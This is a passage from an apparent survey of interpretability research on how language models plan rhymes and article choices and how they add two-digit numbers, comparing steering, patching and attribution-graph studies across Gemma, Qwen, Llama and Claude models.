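where ℓ_j is the error at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j greater than i encourage the model to do work at position i that reduces its error at position j. Wu and colleagues deleted these terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting model became.

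They first tried an artificial task in which each answer was a sum of ten sine values, one for each of the ten preceding inputs. A two-layer transformer can do this if it computes each sine as the input arrives, but not if it leaves all ten until the end. The error was 0.0074 with ordinary training and 1.26 with myopic training, the same as for always answering zero. Transformers therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. On ordinary text, the experiments suggested little pre-caching in a model of GPT-2's size, but a noticeable amount in Pythia 2.8B, a larger open model.

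*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a later study of Gemma 2, also supports the breadcrumbs explanation for ordinary text. Researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the model's internal state, then checked which features the map relied on. The map relied more on features directly useful for the next token than on those that looked pre-cached.

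Every rhyming couplet forces a writer to choose a word well in advance, which ordinary text rarely does. Ma and Rui found that on ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better.

### An improvised rhyme and planned code

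In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line about the carrot to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that met two criteria. First, a word that the model would write later had to be among the tokens the feature promoted most. Second, subtracting the feature at an earlier position had to change the next token, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. These criteria are close to the forward and backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen require.

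No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. The researchers then inspected the roughly 26,000 features that contributed to "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to words of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers concluded that Gemma improvised the rhyme from sound and theme when it reached the end of the line. However, their criteria could miss a plan for the sound alone, because a feature could steer the line towards words that sound like "habit" without strongly promoting "habit" itself.

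The same model gave mixed results on MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems. The researchers examined 60 problems that the model solved and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left a case unclassified when, for example, the later token already appeared in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

In one planning case, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second element, which Python numbers as 1. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, a feature that promotes "1" was already active. After the researchers subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote "1", and produced a program that failed its tests. The comma therefore seems to have depended on the "1" that was to follow it.

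Another case is much less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number, which has the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers traced a plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the phrase that names the problem, and a transformer's state at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so the feature cannot have represented a plan for this formula. Subtracting it must have affected the answer in some other way, so the count of 13 may be too high.

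The base model, which had no instruction training, solved all 11 problems in the improvisation group but only 7 of the 13 in the planning group. On the tetrahedral problem, it also had features for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and it found the right formula when the researchers suppressed those features. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction training helps a model choose better between plans that the base model can already form. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because there were so few problems and only those the instruction-tuned model had solved were included.

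### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A simpler test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the model must choose "an" over "a" before it writes the profession. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave 458 such descriptions to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The correct article was "a" for about three quarters of the descriptions. The two smallest models always chose "a". Larger models did better on the "an" examples, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of them right.

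In that model's attribution graph, features for "accountant" are active on the word "is" and feed into features that promote "an". The word "accountant" is not in the prompt, so these features cannot simply be copied from it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the features with two interventions:

- **Ablation.** On examples that a model got right, they set its features for the coming word to zero. The correct article became less likely when it was "an".
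- **Boosting.** On examples that a model got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because a model can produce the more common article without relying on the noun. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

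Most of the influence of the vector for "accountant" on the score of "an" passes through intermediate features such as those for "say an". The vector could instead have raised the score directly, perhaps because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the interventions. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped.

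Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, which would leave nothing to plan. To address this, the researchers tested sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must write "is 1" or "are" followed by a larger number, because it is unlikely to have stored "is 1" as a unit. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters always chose the right verb. Smaller ones could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they failed at using the number to choose the verb.

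Maar and colleagues found some support for this in Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model how many keys remained after someone lost 4 of 7, and altered its state at the question mark toward the answer 1. The model then wrote "is" in 93 per cent of runs and "1" in 58 per cent. When they wrote "is" into the answer without altering the state, the model never continued with "1", so the alteration must have affected the number as well as the verb. This was one of their most successful examples, and the effect was much weaker on average.

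The method did not work equally well in other languages. In Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the upcoming noun, the Qwen-3 models had few features for that noun and the interventions had little effect. Chinese requires a particular measure word between a number and a noun, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for the upcoming nouns among ten Chinese sentences. The measure word changed as expected in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and up to 52 per cent in larger ones.

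These tasks give the clearest evidence of backward planning in open models, because the model's representation of a word absent from the prompt affects its choice of the word before it. But the model only has to plan one or two words ahead, much less than in a line of verse.

### Steering a model towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues studied longer plans with a method that needs no transcoder. They used ten groups of rhyming words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each. They then recorded a model's internal state at the end of these lines. To change a rhyme in "-ing" to one in "-ight", they computed

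v = 1.5 × (average state for "-ight" lines − average state for "-ing" lines)

and added v to the model's state at one token while it processed a new line ending in "-ing". For each model and pair of rhymes, they searched all the layers and a few token positions for the place where this had the largest effect. They tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately.

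Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

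The researchers used a test they call regeneration to find out whether the earlier words in a line prepare for the rhyme. They took a second line that the model had written, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model complete the fragment with no indication that it came from a poem. Someone who sees only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", for example, will probably write "light". If a model often restores a word with the intended rhyme, the preceding words must make that rhyme likely even without the first line.

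Some rhymes will appear by chance, since English has many common words in "-ight". The researchers estimated the chance level from how often words from the other rhyme groups appeared. All 23 models scored above that level. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one. From this, the researchers report planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, although it was weaker in models that small.

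A model could do fairly well on this test by preparing for the rhyme only at the end of the line. In the example, "golden" makes "light" a likely choice, so the model might have settled on "light" just before writing it. Subject matter may also contribute, because lines that end in "-ight" are often about light and darkness, and the average difference between the two groups of lines may reflect some of this meaning as well as the sound.

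Maar and colleagues used the same method on questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering towards "heart" made the models answer with "heart" and use "a" before it more often. Article use shifted as expected in all 23 models.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in the Qwen-3 models. They collected 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if words sharing only a vowel also count. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another, the new sound appeared in about 40 per cent of the largest model's lines. This is forward planning by their definition, at least for a sound. In the two largest models, the words before the rhyme also changed more than random variation would explain.

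However, the changed words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers removed the last word from the steered line and from the model's original line, then had the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from either line. If the model had chosen its words to prepare for the new rhyme, the steered line should have led to it more often.

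In a minority of couplets, they did find features that promote a particular word shortly before it appears, often in a set phrase such as "in the night". They tested these features by steering the models on fragments of children's stories. Steering towards "night" produced sentences like "She saw a cat in the night", and steering towards "dream" produced "a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, were coherent, and had earlier wording that set it up. This looks like planning within a short phrase, and would be enough to raise a score on the regeneration test.

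### The search for the planning site

Ma and Rui tested whether other models also plan at the line break. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They ran the model on one prompt but replaced its state at a single token with the state from the other prompt. In one successful run, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" although the prompt ended in "fright".

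Gemma 3 27B was the only one of 14 models in which replacing the state at the line break often changed the rhyme. In its early layers, the researchers could change the rhyme by replacing the state at the last word. Around layer 30 of 62, this stopped working well and replacing the state at the line break began to work. Its success rate peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33.

In the largest Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models, the last word remained effective in every layer, while the line break had almost no effect. The researchers also replaced all layers at once, in case the line break had little effect only because the relevant information was spread over many layers.

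| Model | Rhyme changed, last word replaced | Rhyme changed, line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probing, by contrast, showed that information about the coming rhyme was concentrated at the line break in the largest model of each family, and that the signal grew with model size. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B therefore contain this information at the line break but barely use it there.

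Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads, the units within attention layers that move information between tokens. At the line break, three of them attend almost entirely to the last word of the first line. The researchers changed the state at that word, recorded what the five heads passed to the line break, and inserted only these outputs into an otherwise normal run. The rhyme changed in 57 per cent of cases, about 90 per cent of the best result from replacing the whole state. Replacing one head's output at a time had no measurable effect. These figures are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and success at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs.

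Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma 3 27B. It also worked in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In that model, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect in four couplets. These heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they mostly influence the output near the end of the second line.

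Even in Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme can reach later tokens without passing through the line break. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break, the model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme fairly well. The same was true when they blocked attention only to the last word before the break. The model failed when they blocked both.

In the newest reply, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's experiment on four much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. Injecting a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line did not become more likely to rhyme with it. A typical result was "Around the beach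 he soon found out."

The choice of features may partly explain this result. Jacopin could not build attribution graphs for these transcoders and instead selected features that directly promote a word as output. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also active when the word appears in the input, and may influence a line in ways other than directly promoting the word.

A further experiment avoids this problem. Jacopin replaced the entire state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when the state was not replaced, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect on about 1.4 per cent of lines. The two states differed measurably, so the line break contained some information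 about the preceding word, but the model did not detectably use it for the rhyme.

Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where Anthropic's result applies, not as a refutation. The finding also fits the other studies, none of which found a strong effect at the line break in a model this small. The experiment does not show whether Gemma 2 2B plans from the last word, because it left that word untouched.

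### Why the four studies disagree

The four larger comparisons asked different questions about rhymes, as the table shows.

| Study | Models | Target of the intervention | Result for couplets | Test of backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | A specific word | No plan found in one couplet | Removing a feature must change the words in between and remove the later word |
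| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | A rhyme sound | Rhyme changes in all models, usually from the last word | The second line must lead to the rhyme without the first line |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | A rhyme sound | Rhyme changes in larger models, with little preparation | The steered line must favour the new rhyme more than the original line does |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | A rhyme sound | Line break controls the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B | None |

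Planning a rhyme sound is easier than planning a specific word. After a line ending in "bright", a model can keep the sound "-ight" and choose between "night", "light" and "sight" when it reaches the end of the next line. This would count as forward planning in three of the studies but would probably fail the test that Nainani and colleagues used. Their negative result for one couplet therefore doesn't contradict finding, in other small models, a rhyme sound that researchers can change.

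The evidence that models plan specific words is weaker in the open models. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models at the line break towards either "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The two words rhyme, so a change in rhyme sound cannot explain the effect. But the opening lines used to compute the steering vector strongly suggested one word or the other, so the vector may have conveyed a topic instead of a specific word.

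The two tests of backward planning also differ in difficulty. Regeneration removes the first line, so the words of the second line are the only clue to the rhyme, and the test can detect even a slight preference for it. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model strongly towards the new rhyme, which might hide a small contribution from the wording. Their test is better at showing whether the preparation makes a practical difference. Neither group applied both tests to the same lines, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tests and how much from the models.

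Ma and Rui's prompts included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they measured only whether the final word rhymed, so they did not address the question. A negative result at the line break means the model gets the rhyme from somewhere else, which is compatible with planning.

### A changed plan or a changed cue

Steering at the last word of the first line has a more basic problem. That word determines the rhyme, so changing the model's representation of it may only make the model read a different word. For example, if steering made the model read "wing" as "bright", a model that looked back for the rhyme only at the end of the second line would rhyme with "bright" without having planned anything.

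The Qwen-3 models seem to work much like this. Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of the second line and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first, where it picks up the rhyme sound. For couplets that had all rhymed before, suppressing these features reduced the rhyming rate to below 20 per cent in all but the smallest model. Boosting them early in the line made the models produce a rhyme more than two words too early. We would therefore expect steering at the last word to change the rhyme whether or not the model plans.

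If causing the later rhyme were enough to make the altered state a plan, any clue in the prompt would also count as a plan. The same problem affects the questions about eyes and hearts, where steering usually worked best at the last word of the question. The intervention may have changed the model's representation of what the question was about, which would naturally change the answer and its article.

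The regeneration results are better evidence of planning than the success of the steering, because they show changes to the words before the rhyme. A model that looks back only at the end of the line would not prepare for the new sound. The results don't show how early the preparation starts. A researcher could test that by steering the first line's last word but preventing the change from affecting the model until it had written half of the second line. If the model still prepared for the rhyme equally well, the words in the first half would not have depended on a plan.

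The line break seems a safer place to intervene because it has no sound of its own, but the five heads in Gemma 3 27B may only copy the last word's sound there for the model to read later. Copying the cue in this way would not amount to planning. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the features at the line break stood for "rabbit" and "habit", which the model had not yet read or written. Of the tests on open models, the "accountant" experiments come closest to this result, though over a much shorter distance.

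### Planning and model size

Within a family, larger models generally show more signs of planning. The Qwen-3 models begin to choose the right verb reliably at 8 billion parameters, and "an" at 14 billion. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already have features for words like "accountant", but far fewer are active when the models choose the wrong article. Hanna and Ameisen therefore describe the mechanism in these models as not yet fully developed. It seems to emerge gradually, with a different threshold for each task.

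Size does not determine where a model stores the rhyme. Steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma 3 12B, and replacing the state there has almost no effect in Llama 3.1 70B. Some difference in design or training must explain this, but nobody has identified it. We can't conclude that Gemma 3 27B plans better than Llama 3.1 70B, since a model could plan from the last word without using the line break.

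Larger models are also better at rhyming, which makes the trend harder to interpret. All the planning measures that Maar and colleagues used rise with rhyming ability. When they considered only cases with reliable rhymes, the measures agreed less closely, and models that began to prepare earlier did not necessarily rhyme better.

Jacopin raises another problem with comparing models by steering. The difference between two average states is about 4 units long in a small Llama model and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying it by 1.5 in every model produces changes of very different sizes. The warning is fair, though part of the gap may exist because the models' ordinary states also differ in length. Jacopin's own replication used a fixed layer about four fifths of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and usually found it earlier. The replication is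 therefore weak evidence of how well their steering works at its best.

Ordinary training may also limit planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the model always sees the correct preceding words, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake does not make the next prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so a badly chosen word affects what follows. They suggest that such training could encourage more planning, but they did not test this.

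## Adding 36 and 59: approximate and exact paths in parallel

There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can study addition in a model far more thoroughly than rhyming or recalling capital cities. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets all of these sums right. Ameisen and colleagues traced how it completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95" without writing out any steps. In the graph, the model estimates the size of the sum along one path, finds the last digit along another, and combines the two.

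### Operand plots

Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on "calc: a+b=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded a feature's activity at the equals sign. An operand plot displays the results on a grid, with a along one axis and b along the other. The shape of the active region shows what the feature detects. The design follows Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), who drew such plots for single neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*.

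| Active region | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| A band parallel to one axis | One number lies in a certain range |
| Evenly spaced lines parallel to one axis | One number ends in a certain digit |
| A regular grid of points | Both numbers end in certain digits |
| A single patch | Both numbers are near certain values |
| A diagonal band | The sum lies in a certain range |
| Evenly spaced diagonal lines | The sum ends in a certain digit |

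For two-digit addition, the plot is a complete description of the feature. Researchers have nothing comparable for a "Texas" feature, which they label by reading examples of text that activate it. The plots also revealed mistakes in labels made that way. The team had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next in the examples. Its plot showed that the feature was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for features with vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds involved in refusing a request.

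### An estimate and a last digit

The graph for 36 + 59 begins with features for each number, its approximate size, and its last digit. On the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature that responds when one number is near 36 and the other is near 60. That feature activates another for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The two paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs "95". The full graph also contains a path of intermediate precision.

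A rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to determine the sum if the estimate is off by less than 5, because the sum is then the nearest number with that last digit. Here the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, so the answer is 95.

This method does not require carrying. A person who adds the tens digits of 36 and 59 gets 8, then carries 1 from 6 + 9 to get 9. The model estimates the whole sum, so its estimate already includes what the last digits contribute.

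### Why the model needs a lookup step

The features for pairs such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" are called lookup features because they work like entries in an addition table. They provide an intermediate step, since a single thresholded unit cannot go straight from the two numbers to a feature for their sum.

Suppose a unit receives an input u(x) from the first number and v(y) from the second, and fires when the total is greater than a threshold θ. To detect that a sum is 5, it must fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3:

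u(1) + v(4) > θ

u(2) + v(3) > θ.

Adding these two lines and regrouping the terms gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 2θ.

At least one of the brackets must therefore be greater than θ, so the unit also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. They say it applies to the model's own neurons as well as their transcoder's features, because both apply a threshold to a sum of inputs. A one-step unit for sums that end in 5 is impossible for the same reason, since a unit that fires for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must also fire for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9.

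An extra step solves the problem. A lookup unit with a threshold of 1.5 might receive 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9, so it fires only when both conditions hold. A later unit can add the outputs of the lookup units for all digit pairs whose sum ends in 5 and fire when any of them is active. A complete lookup table needs 55 entries if the order of the digits does not matter.

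The connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku follow this pattern. Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems. Virtual weights are the part of each connection that is the same on every prompt. Features for outputs ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The graph for 36 + 59 therefore shows one instance of a more general circuit. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

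### Suppressing each path

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph in the original model by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values.

| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Exact path suppressed, output "98" |
| Second number ends in 9 | Exact path suppressed, output "91" |
| Approximate size of either number | Approximate path suppressed, exact path largely unaffected |
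| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |

There may be no simple rule for which wrong digit appears when a digit's features are suppressed, because the intervention pushes them to negative values that they never have in normal use. When the 6 was suppressed and the model answered "98", it might have added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt, and the graph contains no evidence that one digit would stand in for another.

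Both wrong answers begin with 9. Damaging the exact path changed the last digit but not the tens digit, as we would expect if the tens digit came from the estimate. These wrong answers are better evidence that the two paths are partly independent than the changes in other features are, because some of those changes follow automatically from how the graph is built.

### The same feature in tables, citations and code

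Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in many passages that contain no written addition problem, so the model probably did not learn it only from written sums. In a table of astronomical observations, each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had begun at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a financial table, a monthly cost rose by about 9,000 dollars from 26,880, and the next entry began with 35.

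The feature was also active in academic citations. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. The feature was active because 1959 ends in 9 and 36 ends in 6. In the graph, five kinds of features from the simple sums combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

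Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is more convincing than the 98 in the simple sum because the new last digit matches the inserted pair, as 9 plus 9 ends in 8. The model has probably seen many citations that pair volume 36 of this journal with 1995, and memorisation may also support the answer. But the swap shows that the prediction depends on a feature that the model also uses for addition.

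The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. It correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", as they would in a simple sum. They also feed into features that use 9 in the multiplication, while features for the type of expression indicate that a further step remains. The model seems to use the same addition features whether it needs to output the sum or pass it on. Like Texas in the Dallas question, the 9 appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Lindsey and colleagues say this graph suggests a general strategy, but they don't yet know how the model recognises that a journal citation or a table calls for addition.

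### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers traced the one-word answer and found the same kinds of input, lookup and sum features as for the shorter prompt.

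The model's explanation is a correct way to do the sum, but it doesn't match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model learned to explain addition and to do it separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Its method of adding in a single forward pass, which no text describes, developed because it produced right answers. A graph can miss part of a computation, so we can't rule out that the model represented a carry somewhere. But the explanation leaves out the estimate of the whole sum, and the graph and the interventions are both evidence that the model makes one.

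### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues had already asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by memorising answers, and they concluded that the truth is "somewhere in the middle". They studied four open models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each later layer were enough to do arithmetic well. Most of these neurons follow simple rules, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it is one of many neurons that each push the model slightly towards 158.

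A program matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one rule, counting a match when a neuron's activity overlapped with the rule by at least 60 per cent. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. The model could still solve many of these problems because other rules also supported the right answer.

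Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why the method sometimes fails. Contrary to their expectation, the problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, but the neurons contributed less in total to the correct answer. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training and did not replace an earlier method, whereas the general method in the small network for modular addition replaced memorised answers.

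The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku include many of the same kinds of rules. Ameisen and colleagues also describe lookup features and the connections between rules, so they call the result a "graph of heuristics". The difference matters for the dispute about procedures because the graph has an order. A sum feature can work only after a lookup feature has combined the two numbers, whereas the rules in a bag can contribute to the answer in any order.

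### The Clock account

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that a model's internal state for a number a is well described by the values

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of cosine and sine values places the number on a circle, where its position repeats every T numbers. For example, 6, 36 and 86 are all at the same point on the circle with T = 10. The circles and the steadily increasing value a together form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

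They propose that the models add two numbers by turning these circles like the hands of a clock, as the small network for modular addition does. In GPT-J, attention heads first move the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the state at that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real state and 6.1 for a standard statistical summary of the same size.

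These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix, but not that it follows the trigonometric formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b, and they say the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. Periodic patterns in a model's representations are weak evidence on their own. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, develop the same periodic peaks for numbers even though a probe cannot read remainders from them.

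The Clock and the heuristics may describe the same process at different levels. The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, so a neuron that reads from it will follow a rule about last digits. The largest circle and the value a represent the approximate size. This division is much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the Clock and the heuristics don't match completely, because Ameisen and colleagues found some important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, that have no natural description in terms of circles.

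The Clock account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, perhaps because Llama's neurons work differently. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through a smooth threshold. A product can detect in one step that two numbers add to a particular value, which also affects the argument for lookup features. For whole numbers x and y, (x + y − 4.5)(5.5 − x − y) is positive only when x + y = 5. A transcoder feature applies a threshold to a single weighted sum, so one feature could not copy such a neuron from the same inputs. In a graph of a model like Llama, lookup features might therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model.

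### Newer work on arithmetic circuits

Later research on Llama 3.1 8B supports the idea that models reuse their addition circuits. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could move six places around it. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the copied state produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, so many of those errors must have arisen in the conversion to a month.

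Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. These neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle of a different size. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. This connects the two accounts, because individual neurons perform the computation, as in the bag of heuristics, and their outputs are periodic, as in the Clock.

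*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked for these neurons in three publicly available transcoders. The features that mattered for addition were mostly close copies of single neurons, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. At least in this model, the main parts of the addition circuit were not artifacts of the transcoders. The transcoders also contained weaker features that matched the neurons less closely, which the paper describes as a by-product of training.

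Models seem to use some of the same neurons for arithmetic across formats. In three Llama 3 models, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found a common set of neurons for sums written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*). When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. But many of these neurons already represent properties of the result, so the intervention may partly have copied the answer. It is therefore stronger evidence that the formats share a representation of the result than that they share a way of computing it.

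None of these experiments shows how models handle carrying in longer sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits and suggests that a separate mechanism manages the carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a mechanism in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time.

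In their account, the model knows the sum of the digits in the current column and estimates how much the columns to the right will add. They define the exact value of this amount as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

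The model's internal state varies smoothly with Φ, as if the model estimated Φ and then rounded it down to get the carry. A small error in the estimate is harmless when Φ is 1.51 but can change the carry when Φ is 1.98 or 2.02. The wrong digits were usually off by one and occurred mainly when Φ was close to a whole number. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59, Qwen3-4B appears to combine an exact result for one column with an approximate result for the rest of the sum.

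*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained only on multiplication learned to represent carries explicitly when the problems were suitably formatted. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics in large models, because training on general text never required them to learn a systematic way to carry.

### Algorithm, retrieval or both

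Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the last digit of 6 + 9, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, and so have many people. The addition method taught in schools relies on the same table of one-digit sums, and it is a standard example of an algorithm. Whether the model follows a procedure therefore depends on how it uses the memorised facts.

The feature for 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums, counting both orders, and the model combines its result with an estimate from another path. This contradicts the strict retrieval view, in which the model retrieves whole answers and would need a separate entry for each sum. The approximate path is closer to the blending of similar sums that the view predicts, because a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 treats such sums alike. But blending could not supply the last digit, which differs even between 36 + 59 and 36 + 58.

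The circuit is a procedure that includes retrieval. Kambhampati's remark that models mostly don't learn "the algorithm" may still be right if he means the method taught in school, since the graph shows a different one. The model's perfect score doesn't show whether it calculates or recalls its answers, because a complete table of answers would score just as well, and most two-digit sums probably appear somewhere in the training text.

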